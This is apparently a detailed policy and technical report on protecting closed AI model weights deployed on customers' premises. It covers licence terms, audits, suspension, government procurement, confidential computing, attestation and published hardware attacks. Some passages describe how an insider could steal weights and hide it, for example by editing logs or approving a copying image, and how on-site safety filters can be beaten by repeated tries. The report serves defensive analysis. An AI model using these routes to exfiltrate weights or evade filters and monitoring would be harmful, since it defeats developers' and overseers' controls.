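Mistral AI sets the lowest threshold for notice. A customer must notify it in writing immediately if the customer suspects that someone has gained unauthorised access to a product or its weights. The notice must give the product involved, the time, nature and impact of the incident, and the measures the customer has taken or proposes. The customer must then take any steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, at its own expense.

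Google's terms require the customer to report a breach once it becomes aware of one, so a customer with only a suspicion can investigate first. The breach must involve disclosure to, or access by, somebody other than a Designated Person, or the destruction, loss or alteration of the files. An administrator who copies a model for himself is a Designated Person, so this clause, read literally, does not require a report until he gives the copy to somebody else. For software, a separate clause covers most such cases by requiring the customer to report any unauthorised use it learns of.

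Cohere's client agreement has no clause on incident notices, and its confidentiality clause does not require the client to report a leak. The partner's contract with the client might require it. Data protection law usually would not require a report, since it generally covers leaks of personal data, and a model file on its own would seldom count as personal data.

Customers also have reasons not to report a theft. A firm that reports one may be supplying proof that it broke its own security duties. Google can withdraw its models for such a breach, and under Mistral's terms the customer pays for the clean-up. A firm that hides a known leak, however, breaks another promise and looks much worse in court if the leak comes out later. That risk may persuade a bank with a compliance department to report, but it is less likely to persuade an administrator who is the only person to notice something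 odd in a log and would rather ignore it.

### What an auditor could find

Mistral's audit right is the strongest published. Mistral or an auditor of its choice can enter the premises and examine the computer systems. An auditor could count the installations, compare them with the order, read the access logs and check whether the servers accept portable drives. However, the customer has ten business days before the audit, which is long enough to remove an extra installation. Software companies have long used such clauses to find customers that run more copies than they paid for, and the clause is better suited to that than to finding a thief.

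Access to the systems could also expose the customer's secrets. A law firm cannot easily let a supplier's auditor browse servers that hold clients' documents, and Mistral's additional terms contain no specific protection for such material. The firm would have to negotiate one, such as a term that has its own staff extract the records while the auditor watches.

Cohere can inspect a client's use of its products during business hours but must not interfere unreasonably with the client's work. The client must provide reasonable assistance and information, but the contract does not expressly let Cohere enter the building or log in to the servers. The contract also does not limit Cohere to one audit a year, so it could inspect again soon after an unsatisfactory audit.

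Both developers keep their audit rights for a year after the contract ends, and during that year an auditor can check whether the customer deleted the model. Cohere can also ask the customer to certify that it has removed the products from its environment. Although the certificate relies on the customer's own search, it makes someone there look for leftover copies before signing, and a false one would help Cohere in a lawsuit.

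### An administrator copies the weights in month two

In the earlier example, a law firm's administrator copies the model to a portable drive and sells it. Suppose the licence runs from January to December, and he makes the copy in mid-February without anyone at the firm noticing.

If the model is Mistral AI's and the order limits the number of seats, the next usage report arrives in April and shows the same number of seats as before. Mistral hears about the theft only if a colleague of the thief becomes suspicious, perhaps because a log shows a huge file transfer on a Sunday, or if an audit uncovers it. The thief would probably help the firm prepare for an audit, and he could edit the logs beforehand. An auditor might still find a gap in them, or a trace of the drive in a record the thief forgot. Mistral's audit right lasts until the end of the following December, more than 22 months after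 the theft, but Mistral would need a reason to visit this customer and look for this problem.

The usage report for Cohere's model is just as uninformative. If the firm discovers the theft in March, Cohere's standard agreement does not require it to tell Cohere, although it would have to provide information that Cohere reasonably requested in an audit. In January the firm deletes the model within five days and, when Cohere asks, certifies the deletion. The certificate is true, but it covers only the firm's own environment, and the stolen copy is on a drive that the buyer now owns.

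If the stolen model is one of Google's translation models, which are licensed as software, the firm must report the theft promptly once it knows. Until then, Google depends on whatever checks its main agreement allows. If the model is Gemini, which Google operates itself, the thief would have to be one of the staff who operate it or somebody who carries a disk out of the building. Google might catch a staff member through its own access records, without a report from the firm. To catch somebody taking a disk, Google would rely partly on the firm's guards and the firm's list of disks.

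If nobody at the firm looks for signs of theft, the developer will probably learn of it from outside the firm, when a researcher finds the files for sale or a new service gives answers suspiciously like the model's. The developer could then trace the files to the firm if they carry a mark, such as the one Mistral uses for copies sold through resellers. Someone who buys the stolen files, runs the model privately and tells nobody could keep the theft hidden indefinitely.

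### Suspending a model on a disconnected machine

If a customer breaches its security duties, Google may immediately suspend or terminate the customer's use of any or all Google models. It can also suspend an AI service if it suspects that the customer is reverse engineering a model or building a competing product. Cohere may suspend a client, or have the partner do so, once it determines that the client has broken the use restrictions or used the products without authorisation. Mistral AI's additional terms leave suspension to the main agreement, except for media companies that misuse its news feature.

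On a hosted service, a suspension takes effect when the developer closes the account. The datasheet for Google's air-gapped racks describes a system that "is built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", so Google cannot shut it down remotely. If the customer operates the site, Google can impose an immediate suspension only by sending written notice. The customer loses the right to use the model when the notice arrives, and every further use adds to Google's legal claim, but the machine keeps running until somebody on site stops it.

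Google's own operators could stop Gemini, but they work in the customer's building and need the customer to let them in. A law firm would have little reason to refuse them entry, since it would face a lawsuit it would probably lose, but a ministry in a political dispute might take that risk.

Cohere can withhold new versions and tell the partner to end support, but neither step stops an installed model from running. Cohere also reserves the right to build in "measures designed to verify or prevent unauthorized or illegal use". A licence key that expires would be one such measure. Cohere would need something of this kind to enforce its legal right by shutting the model down.

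Cohere can end the agreement if the client does not correct a material breach within 14 calendar days of receiving notice. The firm can disable its drive ports in that time, but it cannot retrieve the stolen copy, and the agreement does not settle whether better security counts as correcting the breach. Cohere would presumably argue that the loss of a secret cannot be corrected.

### Extra fees, destruction orders and damages

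If an audit uncovers unauthorised use, Mistral AI may charge the fees that the customer should have paid or order it to destroy the unauthorised copies, and it keeps its other legal remedies. Charging fees and ordering destruction work well against a company that bought fifty seats and uses eighty, but they work badly after a theft. The price list doesn't cover a third party running the model on its own servers, and the destruction order binds only the customer.

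The developer could instead sue the customer for its losses. How much it could recover depends on the liability clause, and published clauses differ widely. Google's public-sector master agreement limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and excludes lost revenue and profits. An air-gapped customer's agreement may be different, but under this clause the customer would owe little for a theft early in the contract. If a customer paying $100,000 a month lost the weights in month two, it might have paid only $200,000 by then, which would be the most it could owe.

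The liability cap does not apply when one side infringes the other's intellectual property, which Google defines to include trade secrets. Google would argue that the leak infringed its trade secrets. The customer would answer that the thief infringed them, and that its own fault was poor security. Breach of confidentiality is not listed as an exception to the cap, so many millions of dollars could depend on which description is accepted.

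OpenAI's agreement for hosted services sold through US government contracts also caps liability at 12 months' payments, but the cap does not apply if a party was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Lost profits can count toward the damages when a party breaches confidentiality. OpenAI did not write this agreement for delivered weights, so it shows only what the company has accepted in another setting.

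Cohere caps its own liability at a year's payments but sets no cap for the client, who in principle could owe all the losses Cohere can prove. Proving them would be hard, because Cohere would have to show which sales it lost to a stolen copy of its model. A medium-sized law firm could also go bankrupt long before it covered the loss of a leading model. A client's lawyers would still want to change this clause before signing.

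### Injunctions and trade-secret claims

A developer that learns of a theft early would want an injunction, a court order to stop people using and sharing the files, because damages cannot make a model secret again. Cohere's terms require lawsuits to be brought in Toronto courts under Ontario law, but Cohere can seek injunctions over intellectual property or confidentiality in any appropriate jurisdiction. It can therefore go directly to a court where the buyer is based or keeps its servers. Google's public-sector agreement lets both sides seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions.

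The buyer never signed the licence, so the developer needs a claim that does not depend on it. Trade-secret law provides one in many countries. In the United States, the owner must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information is valuable because others do not have it. A signed confidentiality clause helps show reasonable measures, but a defendant could argue that the developer was careless if it sent readable weights to dozens of customers without requiring any specific security controls. Developers therefore have a reason to write detailed security duties into the contract, even if they never intend to audit compliance.

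Copyright is a less certain basis, because courts have not settled whether it protects numbers that an automated training process produced. Either claim works only against people the developer can identify. A court can order a buyer to delete his copy, but that won't keep the files secret if he has already posted them on the internet.

### When the licensee is the US government

In American procurement, a government that pays for the development of technology can acquire broad rights to use it. Google avoids this with a clause in its terms that classes its air-gapped cloud, including the models, as a commercial product. Unless the agreement provides otherwise, an agency gets only the rights that Google customarily gives to commercial customers. The agency must also stop using the models and delete or destroy them when its order ends. The clause does not, however, preserve all of Google's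 remedies.

Many federal agencies buy through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has negotiated. Paragraph 552.212-4(w) of GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) changes a supplier's standard terms whenever a federal agency is the end user, and it prevails if the two conflict. The paragraph still appeared in the edition of GSA's acquisition manual that took effect on June 13, 2026. GSA's *Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2018) imposes nearly identical rules on purchases that follow other procedures.

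The developer can still carry out audits but must always pay for them, so Mistral could not pass on the cost after finding a breach. It could bill the agency for unlicensed use, but if the agency disputes the bill, it owes nothing until the dispute is over. A related paragraph strikes out any promise to pay future fees, penalties or damages that would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not provided. That could include an open-ended promise to pay for the clean-up after a leak.

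GSA's paragraph weakens the right of immediate suspension more. A supplier may not revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own "except as allowed by this contract". If it believes an agency has broken the terms, it has to file a claim and keep performing the contract in the meantime. Google's staff, for example, might have to keep running Gemini for an agency that Google accuses of leaking its files.

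A developer could argue that the exception covers a suspension right in its standard terms, because those terms become part of the government contract. But that reading would leave almost nothing prohibited, and a separately negotiated right would be much safer. OpenAI's agreement is an untidy example. In the same clause, OpenAI keeps the power to suspend access temporarily to prevent a security risk or another credible risk of harm, and promises to continue performing diligently during any dispute with the government.

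Courts may grant injunctions against the government in such disputes only where a statute explicitly provides for them. This restriction does not protect an employee who steals the weights for himself or the person who buys them, so a developer could still seek an injunction against either.

GSA's paragraph also lets an agency keep confidential information if the law, a regulation or its own retention procedures require it to, as long as it continues to protect the information. Google and Cohere both class their models as confidential information. An agency facing a lawsuit over a decision it made with a model's help could argue that it has to preserve the model as evidence, even though Google's terms require it to delete every copy.

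Claims against an agency follow the Contract Disputes Act. The developer first submits its claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract. It can then appeal the officer's decision to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. GSA's paragraph deletes any clause that names another forum or another country's law, so Cohere could not take an agency to court in Toronto. A separate statute, named in an older government licence from Google, covers patent and copyright claims. It lets the owner seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but not an injunction. It does not cover trade secrets, so a developer would probably have to present the loss of its weights as a breach of contract.

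Agencies that buy outside GSA's contracts may be in a weaker position against developers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) noted that the government-wide clause for commercial purchases was unclear about which terms prevail, and that suppliers' terms could override the contract. GSA's own wording may also change. In July 2026, GSA (2026) told its purchasing staff to follow replacement text for each part of its regulation as it appears, so a developer has to check which version its contract contains.

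GSA has also proposed a clause specifically for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the March 6 draft would have taken precedence over any other AI-related contract terms, including commercial licence terms. Companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June revision exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it would impose substantial obligations on contractors processing government data through language models.

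## How encryption and remote checks protect weights on a customer's hardware

An administrator who can read a model's files can copy them, even if the licence forbids it. Developers can reduce this risk by delivering the weights encrypted and withholding the key until the customer's machine proves that its administrators can't read the decrypted copy. Ordinary disk encryption isn't enough, because the machine has to decrypt the model to run it, and an administrator could then copy it from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware keep the running program's memory encrypted, so an administrator who inspects it from outside the program sees only scrambled data.

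Cloud companies have mainly sold confidential computing to customers who worry about the cloud company's staff. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer has the same worry about the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between the model owner, the data owner and the service provider, which can be a cloud company or an on-premises operator. A bank that runs a model in its own data centre is both data owner and service provider, so the developer has to keep the weights secret from the bank even though the bank controls the machine.

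### How a closed model starts under NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA has published a blueprint for this situation, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated on June 1, 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use NVIDIA's confidential computing to protect model weights on premises, whereas NVIDIA's announcement in May described SpaceXAI's models on Dell's machines only as a plan.

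The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own encrypted memory that runs inside the real one. The developer builds its entire disk image, including the operating system and the program that serves the model. The customer's staff can start and stop the virtual machine, but the developer disables remote login, so they can't work inside it.

Suppose a bank has bought a suitable server and received the encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes what happens next:

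1. The developer signs the disk image and writes a key-release policy, which sets out the hardware, firmware and software it will accept. It loads this policy and the model's key into a key management system in the bank's building.
2. The bank's staff configure the server, switch the GPUs to confidential mode and launch the virtual machine. The weights are still encrypted.
3. A program called the verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
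4. The processor and GPUs supply evidence of their own state and of the software that has loaded. The evidence contains measurements, which are digital fingerprints that change if anybody alters the software. The hardware signs the evidence together with the nonce.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It refuses if it finds unexpected firmware, a changed image, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong mode.
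6. If everything matches, the key service confirms the virtual machine's identity and sends the key through an encrypted channel.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to accept requests.

The signatures are hard to fake because each GPU has a private signing key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software and firmware never have access to this key. The nonce prevents the bank from recording a good answer and replaying it after changing the software.

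NVIDIA's checks also cover how the customer launches the virtual machine. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, one test changes the number or type of virtual processors, and the model should then receive no key. Another tries to attach a debugging tool or save a copy of the virtual machine's memory, and the attempt must either fail or expose no model data.

The administrator in the earlier example, who copied a law firm's model to a portable drive, would get little from such a machine because the files on its disks and the memory he can reach are encrypted. If he modified the disk image to write the weights to his drive, the measurement would change and the key service would not release the key. To get the weights, he would need to find a flaw in the approved software, attack the hardware or gain control of the key service.

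NVIDIA has a second version of the design for companies that run software in containers managed by the widely used program Kubernetes. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for that version, each group of containers runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and the sequence is much the same. But in this version the customer's platform team and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register the approved values for the verifier. To keep control, a developer would want to check those values itself before letting the key service rely on them.

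### Who runs the verifier and the key service

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties so that none of them can obtain everything. The table covers the four parties whose separation matters most for protecting the weights.

| Party | What it controls | What NVIDIA's design withholds from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, disk image, encryption of the model, key-release policy | The customer's systems, stored data and operational logs |
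| Data owner | Who uses the model, what data goes in, how long to keep it | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Operator of the machines | Servers, firmware, storage, network, power | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, verifier's policy, key store | Administration of the server or virtual machine, by default |

A customer that runs its own machines is both data owner and operator. If it also becomes the key-release authority, the developer must again rely on the contract to protect the weights. An administrator with that authority could build a software image that copies the weights to a drive, add the image's measurement to the approved list and run it. The hardware would report the measurement correctly, the verifier would match it to the list, and the key service would release the key, all without any component malfunctioning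 or any encryption being broken.

NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* makes the developer responsible for the verifier, the approved values and the key service, although the developer can contract a "delegated authority" to run them. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, similarly describes the verifier, which decides whether a machine may receive keys or regulated data, as often an independent system.

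In NVIDIA's example, the delegate is Fortanix, a security company that sells both a verifier and a key manager. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, Fortanix offers them as an online service or for installation on the customer's site. For each deployment, the parties name who owns each part. To protect the model, NVIDIA gives the developer control of the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability.

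A key manager can be in the customer's building without giving the customer control of the weights, depending on who can change its policy. A developer could, for example, require its own digital signature on every policy change, so that local staff could keep the key manager running but not approve new software. If local staff have full administrative rights, the developer has little more protection than a promise would give it.

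The chipmakers may also take part in each check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a process in which the verifier can pass hardware evidence to online services run by NVIDIA or Intel. Intel's hosted verifier examines the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. A bank that uses this arrangement has the model on its own premises but can't start it unless both American companies' services are working.

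### Disabling a key does not stop a running model

A developer with a contractual right to suspend a customer could set the key service to deny the next key request. In NVIDIA's tests, the expected result is that decryption fails when the virtual machine or the model starts up. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a customer whose model is already running could keep using it after suspension by not restarting it.

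That could last for months on a stable server, but not forever, because hardware fails and administrators have to restart machines to install many security updates. Fortanix's verifier also produces attestation heartbeats, regular signals that operators monitor, but NVIDIA doesn't describe a missing heartbeat as a reason to shut the model down.

Updates give the developer more influence over maintenance than the customer may expect. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, new firmware, drivers or host software can change the evidence, so somebody must update the approved values before the key service releases a production key again. A bank could fix a serious flaw in its server's firmware the day it learns of it, for example, but the model would not restart until the new values were in place. The bank would want its contract to set a response time for such approvals.

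NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator relaunch or replace a virtual machine to restore service, but even in an emergency the operator gets no readable keys and no login that bypasses the developer's controls. If a repair changes a measured component, the model stays locked until someone has reviewed and registered the new measurement.

### What NVIDIA's design does not cover

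NVIDIA says the protections should stop a server administrator from reading the virtual machine's memory, taking readable weights from a disk or attaching ordinary debugging tools. More generally, nobody with privileged access to the host, storage or network should be able to see the weights through normal control of the platform.

Encryption and remote checks do not protect against vulnerable software inside the virtual machine. The program that serves the model must both read the weights and process whatever users send it. If a user finds a flaw in that program that lets him run his own commands, they run inside the protected area. The machine would still pass attestation at its next start, because it would be running the software the developer approved.

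They don't cover side channels either, such as timing or patterns of memory use that reveal something about encrypted data. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the verifier or key service. These exclusions matter more on a customer's site than in the developer's own data centre, because the customer chooses who enters the room and may employ the administrators.

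Some of the gaps endanger the customer instead. The developer supplies the disk image and could include software that copies the bank's data, or might let the application log prompts by mistake. The bank can't inspect the virtual machine while it runs, so it has to check the image beforehand. NVIDIA suggests that sensitive deployments may need a source-code review, an outside audit, a list of the software's components or a reproducible build, which lets the bank confirm that the image came from the code it reviewed. The bank can also block network connections that the model doesn't need. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* denies the machine general internet access and permits only a few named connections.

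Confidential computing does not guarantee that the model will be available, because the operator can still turn off the power, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. This is usually an advantage for a customer running its own server, since nobody can force the customer to keep a misbehaving model running.

### Google's connected server and its 30-minute limit

Google uses the same kind of protected virtual machine for its connected on-site product but checks it continuously. It also allows much less hardware variety. Google Cloud's software runs only on one exact configuration of a Dell server, so Google has a small set of approved states to test and recognise.

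The customer installs the server before ordering the model and sends Google the server's service tags, which identify the individual Dell machine. The customer also subscribes to an Intel service that certifies the processor's security functions, and gives Google the credentials for that service. After a Google technician sets up the software, the customer's administrators assign permissions and create the endpoint, the address where staff and programs send prompts.

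From then on, the server and Google exchange a heartbeat over the internet. The 30-minute limit applies to consecutive minutes without a heartbeat. After a shutdown, the virtual machines that hold Gemini stay off until the heartbeat returns.

Suppose a construction crew cuts a bank's only internet cable at 10:00. The bank's internal network still works, so employees can presumably keep using Gemini. If engineers restore the line at 10:25, users may never notice. If the line is still down, the virtual machines shut down shortly after 10:30, even though the server, its power and the bank's data are intact. When the line comes back at 13:00, the heartbeat can resume, and the model can return once it has loaded. If attestation still fails, Google Cloud tells the customer to contact its Google representative.

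A second Gemini server on the same cable would have shut down too. The bank would do better to buy a second internet connection that enters the building by another route, which costs little compared with a Gemini server. It would also need a plan for problems at Google's end, which can interrupt the heartbeat too.

The time limit protects Google by restricting what a thief can do with a stolen server. Someone who carries the server out of the building has about half an hour before the model shuts down, assuming he can keep it powered, and the server's memory stays encrypted during that time. A shorter limit would give the thief less time, but it would also shut down customers' models over minor network faults. Because the limit applies only to "consecutive" time offline, a connection that fails for 25 minutes, returns briefly and fails again would apparently never trigger the shutdown.

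The heartbeat could also help Google enforce a suspension. If Google stopped responding to a customer's server, the model would presumably shut down about 30 minutes later, without a restart or the customer's cooperation. Google Cloud describes the heartbeat only as a way of maintaining attestation, so this capability is likely but not a documented use. It also gives a ministry reason to worry about the connected product, because a political dispute could end its access as quickly as a contractual one.

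### What replaces the heartbeat without a connection

Gemini also runs on machines that Google cannot contact. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, October 2026) reported an update that lets defence and intelligence users search local text, audio and video with Gemini. The June list, which included no Gemini models, was therefore very likely out of date.

Without a connection, the checks have to happen on site, which NVIDIA's design allows because the verifier and key manager can both run in the customer's building. The verifier also needs reference data from the chipmakers, including the approved fingerprints of GPU firmware. NVIDIA tells operators of air-gapped sites to store this data locally in advance. Somebody then has to maintain it, because if it expires or goes missing, attestation fails and the model can't start.

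A developer could use these expiry dates as a slow substitute for the heartbeat. If the reference data lasted 90 days, for example, the customer would need a new set four times a year to be sure of restarting the model, and the developer would not send one to a suspended customer. But like a disabled key, expired data prevents only the next start, so this is a much weaker control than Google's 30-minute limit.

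The best public description of a disconnected Gemini machine comes from Cirrascale, an American cloud company that announced its version on April 22, 2026. LaPan (2026), in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, described Gemini as available on premises, either connected or fully air-gapped. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reported more precisely that the product was entering a preview and that Cirrascale expected general availability in June or July. Cirrascale's product page offers both the connected and air-gapped versions without giving a future availability date.

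Dell makes the appliance, which contains eight NVIDIA GPUs, and Google certifies it. It can be installed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's building. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that "Google doesn't own this hardware" and that either Cirrascale or the customer does. The appliance is therefore an exception, because Google usually lets others own the machine only when Google can keep checking it.

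Cirrascale's appliance may also conflict with Google's published terms, which permit generative models on the air-gapped cloud only when Google operates the site. Cirrascale sells the appliance as a managed service and does not explain in its announcement who counts as the operator. Google and Cirrascale may have a separate agreement. A customer would want to see the relevant part of any such agreement, because the customer's right to use Gemini would depend on it.

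### An appliance that forgets its model

Driggers described two protections that work without Google's involvement. The appliance keeps the model only in volatile memory, so the model is erased when the machine loses power. The appliance also turns itself off and records a permanent marker if its confidential-computing rules are violated. The customer then has to send it back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

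Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gave a similar account two days later, also based on information from Cirrascale. Neither the company's product page nor LaPan's announcement mentions the volatile memory or the marker, so the evidence for both is one executive's description of his own product. He did not explain what counts as a violation, and a false alarm could leave a customer without a model until a replacement arrives.

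His account also leaves unclear how an air-gapped site would recover from a power cut. If the only copy of Gemini disappears with the power, the site can't reload it without a connection or a visit. A large battery would help with short outages, but the customer would still lose the model whenever a technician had to switch off the machine. The appliance may instead store an encrypted copy on its drives, and Driggers may have meant that only the readable copy disappears. This is plausible because Google's similar connected server has six large drives for the virtual machines' data. A customer should ask which is true, because the answer determines whether an ordinary power failure makes the model unavailable for minutes or days.

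The appliance has to reconnect to Google to get a new version of Gemini, but Driggers said it could do so briefly and over a private connection. Google could check the machine when it reconnects, though he did not say that it does. A customer satisfied with its current version could presumably delay reconnecting.

If a customer never permits an outside connection, Cirrascale can deliver a new model by unplugging and purging the old server and bringing a replacement with the new model on it. The customer then has to trust the purge, because the server leaving its building has processed its confidential documents. When a session ends, the appliance deletes what the user typed by default, but Driggers said customers can choose to save it. Those that do should keep the saved sessions on their own storage.

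### Attacks that researchers published in 2025 and 2026

Recent research casts enough doubt on VentureBeat's statement that even physical possession of the appliance would not give anyone access to the model that the statement is hard to accept without more evidence. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in which confidential programs run.

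TEE.fail requires physical access to the server and equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs*. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the newer type, which Intel's and AMD's latest protections use.

The researchers extracted secret keys from protected memory, so the encryption did not keep its contents fully private. They also extracted attestation keys, which the hardware uses to sign its evidence. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and a key service that trusted the signature could then send the model's key to a machine whose owner can read everything on it. The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor's protected virtual machine as its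 starting point.

The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) credits the researchers but repeats that Intel does not promise protection against physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, traces the problem to how current processors encrypt memory and concludes that a fix requires hardware changes, which customers can't install as an update.

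These replies are easier to accept for a cloud company's data centre. *TEE Anchor* points out that the attacker has to install a device on the machine, so closely guarded sites are more resistant. A cloud company guards its servers from the customers who rent them. On a customer's premises, the people guarding the server work for the organisation that the developer wants to protect the weights from. The cameras, visitor escorts and equipment records in Google's licence terms therefore remain necessary even when the weights are encrypted. They make it harder for one dishonest technician to work undisturbed, but they wouldn't stop a customer determined to take the model.

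Most banks would not risk a lawsuit and their reputation to attack a server running software they had rented, but an intelligence agency, or a company under pressure from one, might. Ars Technica's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blamed both large and small suppliers for exaggerating what secure enclaves can do. NVIDIA's blueprint is better than most marketing in this respect because it lists physical attack as an exclusion, though only in the chapter on threats.

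*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack, in which software alone could extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors without physical access. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from such secrets, so whoever obtains one can undermine the guarantee that a particular processor is genuine and running up-to-date firmware. For an on-premises developer this is arguably worse than a physical attack, because there is no device for a guard to notice. According to the paper, AMD has introduced mitigations for some related attacks on memory, but not all.

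NVIDIA's list of supported processors still includes Milan, a fairly old design, alongside a newer AMD generation. A developer can leave Milan out of its key-release policy so that no customer can start the model on a Milan processor. One advantage of controlling the policy is that the developer can respond to new research without first recovering the weights. Machines already running the model would be unaffected until they restart.

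*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference MLSys, reconstructs how NVIDIA's GPU protection works and tests whether data stays protected on its way between processor and GPU. The main data stayed protected, but some of the surrounding information, such as records of where data is in memory, was not encrypted. Exposing this information is much less serious than losing the weights, though it can help an attacker understand a system. The researchers gave their findings to NVIDIA's security team before publication. They also complained that outsiders have difficulty inspecting NVIDIA's proprietary components, which makes it hard to know how many similar gaps remain.

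### How much speed the protection costs

Encryption slows a model down. NVIDIA measured the slowdown by running Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, using the same virtual machine with confidential computing on and off. The table gives the reduction in tokens generated per second for prompts of about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, each with answers of about 1,000 tokens.

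| Simultaneous requests | Loss with short prompts | Loss with long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Only two of these 14 results reach the 98% of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises, and the average loss is about 4%. In the worst result in the table, a customer would need roughly 8% more computing capacity to do the same work, which is a modest increase for a bank that could not otherwise have the model.

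Most of the delay comes from encrypting the instructions and data that pass from the processor to the GPU. This slows small pieces of work more, because each one carries its own overhead. NVIDIA's engineers also changed two programs that run models, SGLang and FlashInfer, to avoid unnecessary waiting in confidential mode, so a customer with older software might lose more performance. NVIDIA also measured how long users wait for the first word of an answer, but left those figures out of its table.

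Until recently, there were few independent measurements of how confidential computing affects performance. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) published what they believed were the first public benchmarks for Blackwell GPUs. Most earlier public work had tested only a single GPU of the previous generation. Their company, Tinfoil, runs every model it serves with confidential computing, so it bears any performance loss itself but also has a commercial interest in the technology.

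The administrative work may bother a customer more than the lost speed. NVIDIA's validated configuration does not support dividing a GPU among several virtual machines, so a small department can't easily share one. One common version of Linux lacks some of the software the host needs, so an operator that wants to keep using it has to install special builds. Each of these choices also has to match the approved values, or the model won't start.

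### Attestation does not show what people ask

Attestation lets a developer check which software is running on which hardware. The logs in NVIDIA's design record the virtual machine's identity, the version of its image, the policy in force, the time and whether the key service released the key. NVIDIA deliberately excludes prompts, answers and customer data. A developer therefore couldn't use the logs to distinguish an employee who summarises contracts from one who plans a cyberattack, as long as both used the approved model.

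Customers buy the product largely for this privacy. NVIDIA's *Introduction* promises that the developer sees neither inputs nor outputs. Google's heartbeat has the same limitation, since a healthy signal shows that an unaltered copy of Google's software is running at the bank but not what the bank's staff are typing into it.

Confidential computing keeps the files secret and also lets the developer influence what the model does. The developer builds the disk image, so it can include its safety stack, and attestation then proves that the customer hasn't removed or altered the stack. A filter in the image can block a dangerous request without sending a report outside.

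The developer decides which events its software emits, but under NVIDIA's design the operator decides whether to collect them, and the customer controls what leaves its network. If the filter blocks 500 requests from one employee in a night, the developer won't find out unless the customer agrees to share that information. An air-gapped customer would have to carry the data out by hand.

A local filter is easier to defeat than the same filter on a hosted service, where the developer can notice someone trying hundreds of variations of a forbidden question and close the account. On site, the person can keep trying until one works. The developer may later learn of the weakness from somebody else and build a better filter, but the customer must then install the new image. The developer can press the customer to do so by withdrawing approval from the old image, which takes effect the next time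 the model restarts. The same difficulty affects classifiers on military networks, where customers have even stronger reasons to keep their prompts from the developer.

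## Who guards the weights in classified government systems

Some closed models run on heavily guarded US government computers, including a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Guards, locked rooms and background checks protect these machines better than most companies protect their own. But the government designed these measures to protect its own secrets, and they protect a developer's weights only where they happen to cover those too.

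### How a US government system wins approval

A senior official, called the authorizing official, must approve a federal computer system before staff can use it for real work. This approval, or accreditation, is called an authorization to operate.

If an Army office wants a closed model to search Secret reports, its staff first work out how much damage a leak, a corrupted file or an outage would do. They then choose security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, with additions for classified systems. These controls range from passwords to fences. Once engineers have put them in place, an assessor tests them and writes up the weaknesses. The authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff must keep monitoring the system after approval, which the official can withdraw.

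NIST's definition of that risk includes harm to "other organizations", so the official could consider a developer's losses. But the official works for the agency, answers for its data and may not know what the weights are worth. A developer that wants its losses considered should address them in its contract, before the official signs.

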